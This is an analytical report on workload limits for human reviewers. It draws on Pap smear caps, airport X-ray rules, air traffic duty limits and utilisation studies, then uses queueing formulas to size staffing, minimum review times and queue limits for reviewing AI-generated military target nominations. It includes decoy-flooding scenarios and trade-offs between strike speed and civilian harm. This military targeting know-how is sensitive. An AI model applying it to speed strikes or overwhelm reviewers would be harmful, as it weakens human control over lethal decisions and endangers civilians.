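A cervical smear, or Pap smear, is a sample of cells from the neck of the womb. A technician searches it under a microscope for the few cells that may be turning into cancer, and most slides contain none. In 1987 Walt Bogdanich of the Wall Street Journal reported that some American laboratories, which critics called "Pap mills", paid technicians by the slide and let them screen far more than they could examine carefully. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, which required regulators to limit the number of slides one person could screen.

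The resulting regulation, 42 CFR 493.1274, limits a technician to 100 slides in any 24 hours across all the laboratories where they work. Technicians who screen for less than eight hours have a proportionately lower limit, such as 50 slides in four hours. This amounts to a minimum average review time of 4 minutes 48 seconds per slide, but technicians can still rush individual slides without exceeding the limit.

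According to the wording Roberson (2012) quoted in comments to federal laboratory advisers, 100 slides is an absolute maximum that laboratories must not use as a performance target. The supervisor has to set a limit for each technician based on performance and reassess it at least every six months. The assessment relies partly on rechecking a tenth of the slides the technician called normal. A technician who misses too many abnormalities should therefore get a lower limit than a more accurate colleague.

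Roberson also pointed out that the cap predates automated screening. In 2003 the Food and Drug Administration approved a device, now known as the ThinPrep imager, that scans each slide and picks out the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. The technician looks at those areas and examines the whole slide only if something seems wrong. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, the agency allowed up to 200 slides a day with this device and 170 with a competitor that followed five years later. In August 2026 New York's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), published proposed revisions to its standards with a lower limit of 80 cervical and other gynaecological slides.

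| Limit | Slides in 24 hours | Average time per slide over eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| New York's proposed standard | 80 | 6 minutes |
| Federal cap | 100 | 4 minutes 48 seconds |
| FocalPoint device | 170 | 2 minutes 49 seconds |
| ThinPrep device | 200 | 2 minutes 24 seconds |

The higher limits turned out to be too generous. Elsheikh and colleagues reported in 2010 that technicians using the ThinPrep device became significantly less accurate when they examined more than 100 slides a day. That year federal agencies clarified that a slide counts as half if the technician looks only at the selected areas, and as one and a half if it then needs a full examination. If a fifth of the slides need a full examination, the maximum is about 142 a day rather than 200. In 2013 a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that a laboratory's technicians average no more than 70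 slides a day with automated screening.

Software that selects what a person looks at makes a higher caseload seem reasonable, in target review as in slide screening. In slide screening, it saves time by letting technicians skip the rest of the slide. If the software fails to select the abnormal cells and nothing else prompts a full examination, technicians will miss them however slowly they work.

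It is hard to tell how many cancers have been caught because of the original 100-slide limit. Congress made other changes at the same time, including to how laboratories test their technicians' competence, so comparing error rates before and after the law could not isolate the limit's effect. The evidence that accuracy falls above 100 slides with a scanning device is a good reason not to raise the limit, but it doesn't establish that 100 is safe.

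### Twenty minutes at the X-ray screen

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) normally limits hold baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray image review. They must then spend at least 10 minutes away from the images, though they can do other work. A consolidated text from the European Commission (2023) has the same wording for cabin baggage. The rule applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow, and it doesn't limit how many bags a screener can examine in the 20 minutes.

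An airport security expert told Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, that the 20-minute limit was probably based on vigilance experiments, which began with Mackworth's clock. It does not come from research on baggage. Airports have a practical reason to question the limit, because many now send X-ray images to a quiet room away from the checkpoint, and staff lose time walking back and forth every 20 minutes.

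Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, tested longer sessions in a laboratory with 71 professional screeners. One group examined images for an hour without stopping, while the other took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes. Each screener did the test twice, once with a weapon or bomb in half the bags and once with one in an eighth of them. Sensitivity did not decline over the hour in either group, and breaks did not measurably affect detection, but screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress.

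The screeners' criterion for reporting a threat did shift, though. After the first 20 minutes, they became readier to report a threat when half the bags contained one, and more reluctant when only one in eight did. Both shifts then levelled off. This fits the expectation theory of the vigilance decrement. One in eight is close to the disputed 10 per cent error rate for Lavender, so a target reviewer might become more inclined to approve targets in the first half hour, with or without breaks.

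Because missing a bomb in a laboratory has no real consequences, the team next ran a four-month study at an international airport. They randomly divided screeners into a group that could work for up to 60 minutes and a group that kept to 20, and analysed the 41 people who completed at least eight sessions, examining 436,512 images in total. To measure detection, the researchers used *threat image projection*, which inserts pictures of weapons and other threats into a small share of the X-rays of real bags. The screener then learns whether the threat was real or planted.

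| | Up to 60 minutes allowed | 20-minute rule |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 22 | 19 |
| Average session | 34.7 minutes | 20.8 minutes |
| Planted threats detected | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Bags sent for a hand search | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Average time per image | 3.6 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

The two groups did about equally well, but their average session lengths differed by only 14 minutes. Screeners in the first group could also stop when they felt tired, so the later minutes of long sessions came disproportionately from people who still felt alert. An airport that required everyone to work the full hour might get a worse result.

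In the longer sessions, detection held up when bags came at a low or average rate but fell when they came quickly. By a rough calculation from the published model, at a pace one standard deviation above average, detection fell from about 87 per cent at one standard deviation before the average time in a session to about 81 per cent at one standard deviation after it. Screeners also became faster and sent fewer bags for a hand search as sessions went on. Buser and colleagues think the screeners were saving effort, as Rubinstein proposed in a 2020 theory of visual inspection. Boredom is probably not the main cause, because detection should then have fallen most when bags came slowly.

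An earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez, also based on planted threats at an airport, found a similar pattern in sessions of up to 30 minutes. Detection stayed steady at slower rates. Above 5.4 images a minute, it fell from 94 per cent to 92 after 20 minutes and 87 after 30, according to the 2023 article. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) gives the fall as only 2 percentage points, so the size of the late drop is uncertain. If the larger figure is right, 20 minutes is a sensible limit for a busy checkpoint, although the limit was not derived from one.

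Buser and colleagues suggest allowing sessions of 30 to 40 minutes if other airports get similar results. That fits a survey in which screeners said that continuing became difficult after about 39 minutes on average, and that about 32 minutes was ideal. Preferences varied a lot, as did ability. Differences between individuals explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as session length, pace, time of day and date combined.

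Officers describe reviewing one to three target nominations a minute, well below the pace at which these airport screeners' performance declined. A 20-minute limit would therefore be hard to justify from the airport evidence alone. But a nomination can take far more thought than a bag that a screener clears in four seconds, and a reviewer with a backlog may not be free to stop when tired.

### Hours on duty in air traffic control

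American regulations bar tower controllers from working more than ten hours in a row except in an emergency, and require a full day off every week. In 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration increased the rest between shifts to ten hours, and to 12 before a midnight shift, after a panel of experts reported on fatigue. Britain also limits controllers to two hours of unbroken operational duty, normally followed by a break of at least 30 minutes.

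Research on lost sleep firmly supports the rest rules, but the evidence for a particular limit on unbroken duty is much weaker. The live-traffic study mentioned earlier found no decline, but it had only 16 operators. The two-hour limit looks like a reasonable judgement by people who know the work, informed by general research on fatigue, rather than a measured breaking point.

Shorter watches also mean more handovers. A controller who takes over a busy sector has to learn where every aircraft is and what the previous controller intended. A target reviewer who inherits a half-finished case has the same problem, so it makes sense to schedule breaks between cases where possible.

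Limits on working hours do not control how busy those hours are, so an air traffic controller just back from a break can still have too many aircraft to follow. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) warned that growth in air traffic threatened to overwhelm the system, and discussed controllers' mental workload together with their vigilance.

### How many missiles can one person supervise?

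Researchers who study drones first approached this question with a simple formula. Suppose a vehicle can look after itself for a period *NT*, called neglect time, and then needs an operator for a period *IT*, called interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the number of identical vehicles that one person can handle, known as the fan-out, as

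*FO* = *NT*/*IT* + 1.

If each vehicle runs alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can supervise at most ten vehicles. That person would be busy every minute, with no time to rest or deal with a surprise, so researchers also measure utilisation, the share of time a person is occupied. With seven vehicles, utilisation would be 70 per cent.

The 70 per cent figure is best known from an experiment that Cummings and Guerlain published in 2007 on the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. The 42 participants, all U.S. Navy personnel, used a simulator with two screens, one of which showed the missiles and targets on a map. They had to track 8, 12 or 16 missiles and redirect them when circumstances changed, while doing other tasks of varying difficulty.

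Participants coped with 8 and 12 missiles, but with 16 they did significantly worse on three objective measures of performance and on awareness of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain noted that air traffic controllers show a similar decline when managing 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11. They concluded that performance drops significantly once people are busy more than 70 per cent of the time, and proposed that planners use this figure to decide how many operators they need.

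### How firm is the 70 per cent figure?

Other studies found effects at similar levels of utilisation. Lee, Kolling and Lewis, in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*, cite air traffic simulations by Schmidt in 1978, in which delays grew rapidly as utilisation rose from 65 to 75 per cent. They also cite a 2010 study by Cummings and colleagues, in which the 70 per cent effect reappeared among people who controlled several drones with planning software.

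In Schmidt's study the harm was delay, which grows in any queue as the person serving it gets busier, even if that person never makes a mistake. The Tomahawk experiment measured how well people redirected missiles. Neither tested whether a busy person approves more wrong targets. A reviewer at 80 per cent utilisation might catch the same share of wrong targets but fall behind, or might keep up by looking less carefully.

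Lee and colleagues' own experiment found no threshold at all. They had 28 students set the speeds of simulated aircraft to avoid collisions, in bursts of work lasting between 75 seconds and four minutes. Each burst followed a break of 8 to 30 seconds, timed so that the students were busy 90 per cent of the time by the end of every cycle. Just after a break, the figure was as low as 33 per cent. The chance of an error on each task rose in a straight line:

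error rate = 0.235 + 0.136 × utilisation.

The line gives error rates of 28 per cent at a utilisation of one third, 33 per cent at 70 per cent and 36 per cent at 90 per cent, so the students made most of their errors for reasons other than being busy. If the line is right, cutting utilisation from 90 to 70 per cent prevents fewer than one error in ten, and there is no threshold at 70 per cent.

In this experiment, utilisation rose within each burst as time passed since the last break, so the students may have been reacting to the time without rest rather than to utilisation itself. They were also beginners with five minutes of training, and no trial lasted more than 20 minutes. The experiment is still a reason to treat 70 per cent as a planning figure with a wide margin. The number of missiles or aircraft is even less transferable, because 16 easy cases can take less time than four hard ones.

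Utilisation is also an incomplete measure of strain. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings use busy time as a stand-in for mental workload in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, which simulates an operator whose attention is affected by workload. But someone who spends an hour on one absorbing case is busy the whole time without being overloaded. Conversely, software that counts only clicks would record a reviewer who is thinking hard as idle.

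Too little work can also harm performance, as the Army map experiment suggested, but it does so less consistently than too much. Hart compared the four-hour low-workload experiment with an earlier one at moderate workload and found that people did better on some measures and worse on others. Those who kept busier were better at finding and destroying targets, but they interfered with the software's tracking. A force that wants alert reviewers should therefore not leave them idle for hours, though it has no comparable figure for the lowest safe utilisation.

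### When a ceiling becomes a target

| Limit | What it restricts | How somebody chose the number | Evidence on outcomes | Did the ceiling become a target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American smear cap | Slides per day, with a proportionate limit for shorter days | Regulators set it after a scandal, before automated screening | Accuracy fell above 100 slides a day with one device; other reforms obscure the cap's own effect | The rule forbids this, as Roberson notes |
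| European X-ray rule | Unbroken viewing during a constant flow of bags | Probably borrowed from vigilance experiments | Buser and colleagues found a decline in longer sessions only at a high pace | Sessions under the rule averaged 20.8 minutes |
| Air traffic duty limits | Hours on duty and, in Britain, unbroken time at work | Expert judgement and research on fatigue | Strong for sleep, weak for the exact length of a watch | Unclear |
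| 70 per cent utilisation | Share of time a person is busy | Simulations of missile, drone and air traffic control | Performance and delays in simulations; no catch rates for wrong targets | It is a research finding, with no rule behind it |

Airport screeners under the 20-minute rule worked right up to the limit on average. The rule was never meant to make them stop earlier, and working to the limit is harmless if 20 minutes is comfortably safe. A daily caseload limit is more dangerous because a manager can easily turn a maximum of 100 into a quota of 100, which a slow technician can meet only by looking less carefully. Israeli officers described superiors shouting for more targets, and such superiors would probably treat a cap on nominations as a quota too.

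The personal limits in the smear rule offer some protection if someone measures each reviewer's errors. Airports test screeners by inserting planted threats into about 1 to 4 per cent of images, and Buser's analysis found that a reasonably reliable score requires about 100 of these tests per screener. At 4 per cent, a target reviewer who decides 60 nominations a day would need about six weeks to see 100 tests. Tests would have to be more frequent to detect a decline during a short campaign, and they would have to look real. In an earlier study that Buser cites, a third of the planted airport images looked unrealistic, which could let a screener spot the test without being any better at spotting a bomb.

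## How could a minimum review time and a queue limit be calculated for targets?

Regulators chose the limits for smears and airport X-rays largely by judgement. An armed force could calculate limits for target review from how many nominations arrive, how long each review takes, how busy reviewers can safely be and how long the intelligence stays useful. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has well-established formulas that connect these quantities, but a force would have to guess several of the numbers.

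### Choosing the minimum

The force would have to settle the review time first. It could measure the catch rate at several review times and choose the shortest one that reaches the rate it wants. In the earlier evidence-accumulation example, where *d′* is 1 after 20 seconds and the reviewer favours neither answer, a catch rate of *C* takes

*T* = 20 × [2*z*(*C*)]² seconds.

That gives 2 minutes 11 seconds for a catch rate of 90 per cent, 3 minutes 36 seconds for 95 per cent and 7 minutes 13 seconds for 99 per cent. Going from 90 to 99 per cent would therefore take more than three times as many reviewers. The starting value is invented, and the model assumes that reviewers can detect every error from the file.

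Adding up the times for the necessary checks gives another estimate of the minimum. The first eight checks in the earlier list take just under nine minutes, although those times are assumptions too. The examples below use an average of ten minutes. Staffing depends on the average, which will be longer than the minimum if some cases need more work. If three-quarters of reviews take ten minutes and the rest take 30, the average is 15 minutes and the force needs 50% more reviewers than it would with a ten-minute average.

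### How many reviewers?

Let *λ* be the number of nominations that arrive per hour, *τ* the average review time in hours and *n* the number of reviewers on station, meaning at their screens and available. Each hour brings *λτ* hours of work, and the reviewers can supply *n* hours. Their utilisation is

*ρ* = *λτ*/*n*.

If the force wants utilisation to stay at or below some ceiling *ρ*\*, it needs

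*n* ≥ *λτ*/*ρ*\*.

Suppose 1,000 nominations arrive in a day, about the number of targets that American forces struck in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to CSIS. That is 41.7 an hour, which at ten minutes each creates 6.94 hours of review work every hour. If working reviewers are busy at most 70% of the time, the planning figure from the Tomahawk simulations, the force needs 9.9 of them, or ten in practice. If half of each shift is resting at any moment, it needs 20 people per shift, or 60 a day over three shifts. Giving everyone two days off a week raises the 60 to 84. Requiring two independent reviews of each nomination doubles these staffing numbers.

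Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that Maven nominates up to 1,000 targets an hour, though this figure may come from the Army's aim of 1,000 decisions an hour. At that rate and 70 per cent utilisation, ten-minute reviews would require 239 people on station, 478 per shift and 1,434 a day. A cell of 20 would have about 50 seconds per decision, down from the 72 worked out earlier.

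| Input | Value in the 1,000-a-day example | Where it comes from | What another value would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations | 1,000 a day | A count of strikes, which leaves out rejected nominations | If reviewers rejected half, 2,000 nominations would need 20 on station |
| Average review time | 10 minutes | Assumed | 5 minutes would need 5 on station, and 20 minutes would need 20 |
| Highest utilisation | 70% | Simulations that did not measure catch rates | 60% would need 12 on station, and 80% would need 9 |
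| Share of the shift resting | Half | Assumed | One-third, as under the European X-ray rule, would need 15 per shift |

### Peaks in arrivals

The formula uses an average arrival rate, but targets do not arrive at a steady rate in a war. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), American forces had hit more than 2,000 targets by 5 March, half of them in the first 24 hours. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that after three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day.

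A force that planned for 400 nominations a day would put four reviewers on duty, who together could complete 24 reviews an hour if they never paused. If 1,000 nominations arrived on the first day, 424 would still be waiting at the end of it, and the newest would wait almost 18 hours. If arrivals then fell to 400 a day, clearing the backlog would take nearly two and a half days of non-stop work.

Even ten reviewers can fall behind within a day. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 nominations arrive in two hours. The reviewers can complete 120 in that time, leaving 130. The last of these waits more than two hours, and the backlog takes another five hours to clear. To stay at 70 per cent utilisation during the burst, the force would need 30 reviewers on duty. It could keep some of them on call, provided it did not count that time as rest.

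### Why waiting grows so quickly

For a single reviewer, the average time from a nomination's arrival to the end of its review is

*W* = *τ*/(1 − *ρ*).

In a single-reviewer queueing model (M/M/1) with reviews averaging ten minutes, the average time from a target's arrival to a decision is 20 minutes at 50 per cent utilisation, 33 minutes at 70 per cent, 100 minutes at 90 per cent and 200 minutes at 95 per cent. A busy reviewer has little idle time to catch up after a cluster of arrivals or a difficult case, so delays last longer and overlap.

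The formula assumes random arrivals and widely varying review times. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general version in a study of office work with AI. The average wait before the review starts is

*W*<sub>q</sub> = [*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)] × [(1 + *c*²)/2] × *τ*,

where *c* is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. When *c* is 1, adding the review itself gives the simpler formula. If every review took exactly ten minutes, *c* would be zero and the wait at 70 per cent utilisation would fall from 23 minutes to 12. A minimum review time could therefore shorten waits slightly by making reviews more uniform, but this would rarely make up for the extra minutes it adds to each one. Bursts of arrivals make waits longer.

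Both formulas describe one reviewer with a separate queue, such as the only lawyer on a shift. Reviewers who share a queue do much better, because a new case can go to whoever is free. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, uses the standard formula for a shared queue. In the example with 1,000 nominations a day, that formula gives these average waits before review:

| Reviewers on station | Utilisation | Average wait before review |
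|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 42 seconds |
| 9 | 77% | 1 minute 49 seconds |
| 8 | 87% | 5 minutes 51 seconds |
| 7 | 99% | 2 hours 56 minutes |
| 6 | Over 100% | Grows without limit |

Eight reviewers would probably be enough if delay were the only concern. The other two protect accuracy, and they are worth having only if people miss more errors when they are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. But with only eight reviewers, the wait would rise to three hours if one were sick.

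### From the life of the intelligence to a queue limit

A queue limit should stop nominations from waiting until their intelligence is out of date. Let *V* be how long an observation stays reliable, *A* its age when the nomination joins the queue and *D* the time from approval to strike. The nomination can then wait for at most *V* − *A* − *τ* − *D*. *n* busy reviewers complete *n*/*τ* reviews in each unit of time, so the longest queue that they can clear in that time is

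*Q* = *n*(*V* − *A* − *τ* − *D*)/*τ*.

In its analysis of limits on human review, *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) explains that, under Little's law, the average wait equals the backlog divided by the rate at which people clear it.

Suppose a truck's position is reliable for 90 minutes. The image is 30 minutes old when the nomination joins the queue, the review takes ten minutes, and the strike takes another 20 minutes to arrange. That leaves 30 minutes for waiting. Ten reviewers together complete an average of one case a minute, so the queue limit is 30 nominations. Some waits will be longer than average. If review times vary as widely as the simple formula assumes, the limit has to be 21 to give a nomination in last place a 95 per cent chance of reaching a reviewer in time. If the position is reliable for only an hour, no nomination can wait.

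Nobody has published how long the intelligence on each kind of target stays reliable. *V* would differ greatly between a moving truck and a bridge, so the force would need a separate limit for each group of targets. It would also have to count *A* from the original observation, because counting from when the nomination joined the queue would have made the old images of the Minab school appear new.

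Limiting each reviewer's work does not by itself control the backlog. *Flow-by-Flow* shows that the backlog stays bounded if the total excess of arrivals over capacity stays bounded, but grows without limit if arrivals exceed capacity on average. If nominations double every year and capacity stays the same, the share that people can review halves every year.

### Releasing work according to the reviewer's load

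The staffing formula treats a reviewer as equally fast at all times. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, instead let working speed depend on how busy the person has recently been. They represent recent busyness as a number *x* between 0 and 1 that changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = (*b* − *x*)/*M*,

where *b* is 1 while the person is working and 0 otherwise, and *M* sets how long past work continues to matter. In an earlier experiment of theirs, people took longest over a task when *x* was very low or very high.

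The proposed rule is to release the next task only when *x* is below a threshold. Savla and Frazzoli proved that this keeps the queue stable, without dropping tasks, at the highest arrival rate possible under any release rule. Holding work back can therefore increase output. For example, a reviewer who never pauses and slows to 15 minutes per case completes four cases an hour, while one who works only 80 per cent of the time but takes ten minutes per case completes 4.8. The proof assumes identical tasks that arrive at regular intervals, and it concerns only speed, so it doesn't show that pauses help people catch errors.

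When there is too little time for every case, it can be better to drop some than to rush them all. *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (Srivastava, Carli and colleagues, 2010) assumes that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, staying low for the first few seconds, then rising steeply and levelling off. In its example, a person has ten tasks and 30 seconds. The best plan is to drop six tasks and spend 7.5 seconds on each of the other four, which gives an expected 3.7 correct decisions. Spending three seconds on each of the ten would give 1.2.

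When tasks also lose value as they wait, the best review time shrinks as the queue grows, until it reaches a critical length. If the queue grows further, it is best to skip the case. This is a mathematical argument for a minimum review time, since a review shorter than the critical length is not worth doing. The benefit was greatest when tasks arrived slowly enough that only one was in the queue at a time.

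The result depends on the S shape. If accuracy rises fastest at the start and then levels off, as in the square-root model, the best plan for a fixed period is to give every task equal time. Nobody has measured the curve for target review, but it may be closer to the S shape, because a reviewer who has read the label without opening the image has learned almost nothing about whether the label is right.

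Later models added the importance of each task and the state of the person. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (Srivastava, Surana and colleagues, 2013) gave each task a weight and a deadline, and used software to suggest how long an operator should spend on it. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (Gupta and Srivastava, 2022) describes software that can advise a person to rest, skip a task, or do it with normal or high care. High care earns a higher reward in the model but is slower and more tiring, so the best choice depends on both the queue and the person's state. The model assumes that the software has an exact measure of this state, perhaps from brain recordings or eye tracking, and that the person follows its advice.

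These models give a fixed reward for good work and a penalty for delay. A force that used them would have to decide how many minutes of delay are as bad as one mistaken strike. If it set the penalty for delay too high, the software would recommend less careful reviews whenever the queue was long, and an opponent can lengthen the queue.

### Four rules for a full queue

When a queue reaches its limit, the force can hold new nominations back, discard some, add staff or shorten reviews. There are no easy alternatives under the utilisation formula. If the nomination rate *λ* doubles, the force must admit only half of the nominations, double the number of reviewers *n* or halve the review time *τ*, or work will pile up.

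Huang and Zhu (2021), in *RADAMS*, studied a similar problem in the defence of industrial computer systems. In what they call an informational denial-of-service attack, the attacker sets off a flood of alerts to hide a real attack. For instance, someone might repeatedly enter wrong passwords for a database while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. Decoys can flood the reviewers of military targets in the same way.

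Suppose an opponent adds 1,000 decoys a day to the 1,000 ordinary nominations in the example, and each decoy is convincing enough to need a full ten-minute review. Ten reviewers at 70 per cent utilisation can review 42 of the 83 nominations that now arrive each hour.

| Rule | Result after one day | What the opponent gains |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Almost 1,000 nominations are waiting, and the newest will wait nearly 24 hours | Real targets move before anyone reviews them |
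| Discard at random | About 500 ordinary nominations go unreviewed | Real targets escape |
| Add staff | The force needs 20 reviewers on station, and 60 more people a day | Analysts are unavailable for other work |
| Shorten review | Each nomination gets about five minutes | Reviewers approve more decoys and more errors of other kinds |

Shortening review is the only one of the four that directly makes a mistaken strike more likely. At five minutes, a reviewer could finish six of the eight checks but would not have time to weigh the expected harm or search for contrary records. With 10,000 decoys a day, each nomination would get about 55 seconds, enough for only the first three checks.

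Reviewers may shorten their checks even if no one orders them to. Bartolucci and Vivo show that when a queue is congested, it is rational for a reviewer to check fewer AI outputs and spend less time on those that still seem risky. In their model, an error that escapes review creates extra work later, and the reviewer can weigh that work against the time saved. Extra work later cannot undo a strike on the wrong building, so a reviewer who responds to congestion as the model predicts would be taking far too large a risk.

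With a minimum review time, an opponent who adds decoys can still lengthen the queue but cannot reduce the time each approval requires. The force accepts delay and the loss of some targets to protect accuracy, but this works only if reviewers use the time to inspect the evidence.

The minimum review time should apply only to approvals. If reviewers can reject a crude decoy in one minute, 1,000 crude decoys a day raise the number of reviewers needed on duty from 10 to 11, while 1,000 convincing ones raise it to 20. However, rejection then becomes the quickest way to clear a queue, so hurried reviewers may reject valid targets.

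The other three rules need safeguards too. Nominations on hold must expire, or reviewers may eventually approve them on old evidence. If the force discards the lowest priorities first, an opponent can exploit the rule by making decoys resemble the most valuable targets. Discarding at random removes that advantage, but it loses valuable and minor targets at the same rate. Additional staff help only if they are trained and rested, and the opponent may be able to build decoys faster than the force can train reviewers.

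Filtering alerts with software might help. Huang and Zhu's system makes some categories of alert less noticeable so that operators can finish checking the others. It reduced the risk by up to 20 per cent in simulations, but the operators were simulated too. An opponent who learned which categories were less noticeable could also hide real attacks in them.

### A procedure that combines the limits

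*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an Australian report on AI agents, recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer and level of risk. Above that maximum, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority work or bring in more reviewers. The report does not list shorter reviews as an option. It gives no figures for the maximum load, so a force would have to work out its own.

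The force could begin by sorting target nominations into bands by urgency and by risk to civilians. The times below are illustrations without experimental support, and defence against incoming fire would need separate rules.

| Band | Nominations a day | Minimum review | Independent reviewers | If the queue is full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned, civilians may be near | 200 | 10 minutes | 2 | Hold, and check the site again before approval |
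| Planned, remote site | 500 | 4 minutes | 1 | Hold until the intelligence expires |
| Fleeting, civilians may be near | 100 | 10 minutes | 2, working at the same time | Let the nomination lapse |
| Fleeting, remote site | 200 | 2 minutes | 1 | Keep tracking, or let it lapse |

If band *i* receives *λ<sub>i</sub>* nominations an hour and each needs *k<sub>i</sub>* reviews that average *τ<sub>i</sub>* hours, the force needs

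*n* ≥ (sum of *λ<sub>i</sub>τ<sub>i</sub>k<sub>i</sub>* over all bands)/*ρ*\*.

These 1,000 nominations would need nine reviewers on station if every review took exactly the minimum time, and 13 if reviews averaged 50% longer. Giving every nomination two ten-minute reviews would need 20. Sorting nominations into bands therefore lets the force give the riskiest cases a second review with fewer reviewers than it would need to review everything twice, provided that someone checks the sorting, because a busy unit could save time by labelling a town as a remote site.

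Staff would rotate between review and rest, finishing a case before changing over where possible. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation for people who supervise AI agents, along with training to recognise signs of fatigue. Two reviewers of the same nomination should start their turns at different times, so that they are not both near the end of a long stretch.

The overflow rule needs a default for when no reviewer is free in time. *SARC* requires the system to refuse an action if no person can review it while refusal is still possible. In target review, a nomination that expires would remain unapproved, and neither software nor an officer could treat the lack of a response as approval. The force should also set the rule before the fighting starts, because a commander with a full queue will be tempted to shorten reviews.

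The rules should not loosen automatically as the number of waiting nominations rises. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes software for submarines that estimates how busy a crew is from the vessel's depth, manoeuvres and nearby contacts. The estimate leaves out some measures of display activity because an adversary might be able to influence them. The thresholds still need testing against records of how well people review.

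Commanders will sometimes have good reasons to approve a target before the minimum time is up. The unit should record who allowed each exception, why, which checks were not done and how old the intelligence was, and someone outside the unit should read these records. At the September hearing that Oliverio covered, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told Congress that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Joseph Chapa, a former officer, urged lawmakers at the same hearing to ask whether anyone can audit a system's decisions afterwards. If exceptions become common, the force has too few reviewers or has set the minimum too high.

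Reid and colleagues suggest tracking the age of the queue, time per review, approvals per hour, how often reviewers overrule the software and how many known errors they catch. Auditors can measure the last of these by rechecking a sample of past decisions with ample time and comparing the results with what reviewers decided under pressure. The sample should include nominations that the system discarded, which Conklin and colleagues would also keep for inspection.

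To show reliably that the catch rate has fallen from 85 to 75 per cent, such an audit needs about 250 errors from each period. If one nomination in ten is wrong, auditors would have to recheck about 2,500 nominations per period to find that many, so planting test cases with known answers would take much less work. If reviewers are spending the required minutes but catching fewer errors, the force should change the checks, the evidence or the rest periods before it lengthens the minimum review time.

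## Can such limits be kept in fast combat, and does any rule require them?

A force can set review limits in peacetime and still drop them on the first day of a war, because the enemy can act during every minute of review. American commanders have good reasons to want speed, and none of the main international or American rules sets a minimum review time that would stop them from shortening a review to seconds.

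### The case for speed

Suppose software finds a rocket launcher that fires and then drives away at 60 kilometres an hour. After a ten-minute review, it could be ten kilometres away. If it instead stays and keeps firing at a town or at friendly troops, a delay meant to protect civilians near the launcher could lead to deaths elsewhere.

The same reasoning applies to a whole campaign. Military planners describe fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and the side that finishes each cycle sooner leaves the other reacting to a situation that has already changed. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by ARI, an advocacy group that wants legal limits on autonomous weapons, accepts that the faster side has a "structural advantage" and that AI extends it. An opponent that doesn't review its targets could therefore keep striking first. In January 2026, Defense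 Secretary Pete Hegseth called for the Pentagon to adopt AI at "wartime speed".

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired U.S. Air Force general, doubts that a targeting system built for fighting insurgents would be useful against a country like China, where the pace and scale of operations would be very different. An hour of checking per target is manageable at five targets a day, but 5,000 a day would require more than 200 people working at all times.

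Software may also improve the review itself. Admiral Cooper promised that people would always decide while AI cut hours or days of work to seconds, which implies that the time is saved in preparation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that much of the data needed for planning air missions and resupplying artillery sits in PowerPoint slides and in spreadsheets that only one unit uses. It argues that software could do both jobs faster and with fewer staff without lowering quality, and that commanders could then reconsider the 72-hour cycle for planning air missions. An officer who no longer has to copy coordinates between files has more time to check whether they are right. But CSET's case studies are predictions, and they don't measure how many errors staff would catch.

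### What the delay would cost

Many targets are buildings, bridges and bases, which planners can review days ahead. A ten-minute review takes up about 0.2 per cent of a 72-hour planning cycle, or 0.7 per cent if software cuts the cycle to 24 hours, and reviewers can work while other staff choose weapons and routes. Somebody still has to check shortly before the strike that the site's use has not changed. A queue for review would cause a much longer delay than the review itself, but a force can prevent queues by having enough reviewers.

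For moving targets the cost is real. If launchers leave at random after an average of *m* minutes, the share that escapes during an extra *t* minutes of review is

1 − *e*<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup>.

If launchers stay in place for an average of 30 minutes, 6 per cent leave during a two-minute review and 28 per cent during a ten-minute review. If they stay for an average of five minutes, 86 per cent leave during a ten-minute review. A force can still strike some of these if a drone follows them during the review. It might reasonably accept losing the rest near a town but not in an empty desert.

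ARI would exempt defences against incoming fire from its proposed minimum review time, but the exemption doesn't make those decisions safe. In 2003, an American Patriot missile crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire and shot down a British Tornado jet. Better identification equipment and training could have helped, but a ten-minute review was impossible. The exemption has to be narrow, or commanders could avoid the minimum by calling any fleeting target an urgent threat.

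An opponent who reviews nothing is faster but wastes weapons on decoys. Suppose half of all nominations are decoys and missiles are scarcer than nominations. A force that never checks destroys about 50 real targets with 100 missiles. A force that rejects 80 per cent of the decoys, but loses 10 per cent of the real targets to delay or mistaken rejection, destroys about 82 with the same number. Where missiles are plentiful and time is short, the faster force may still have the advantage.

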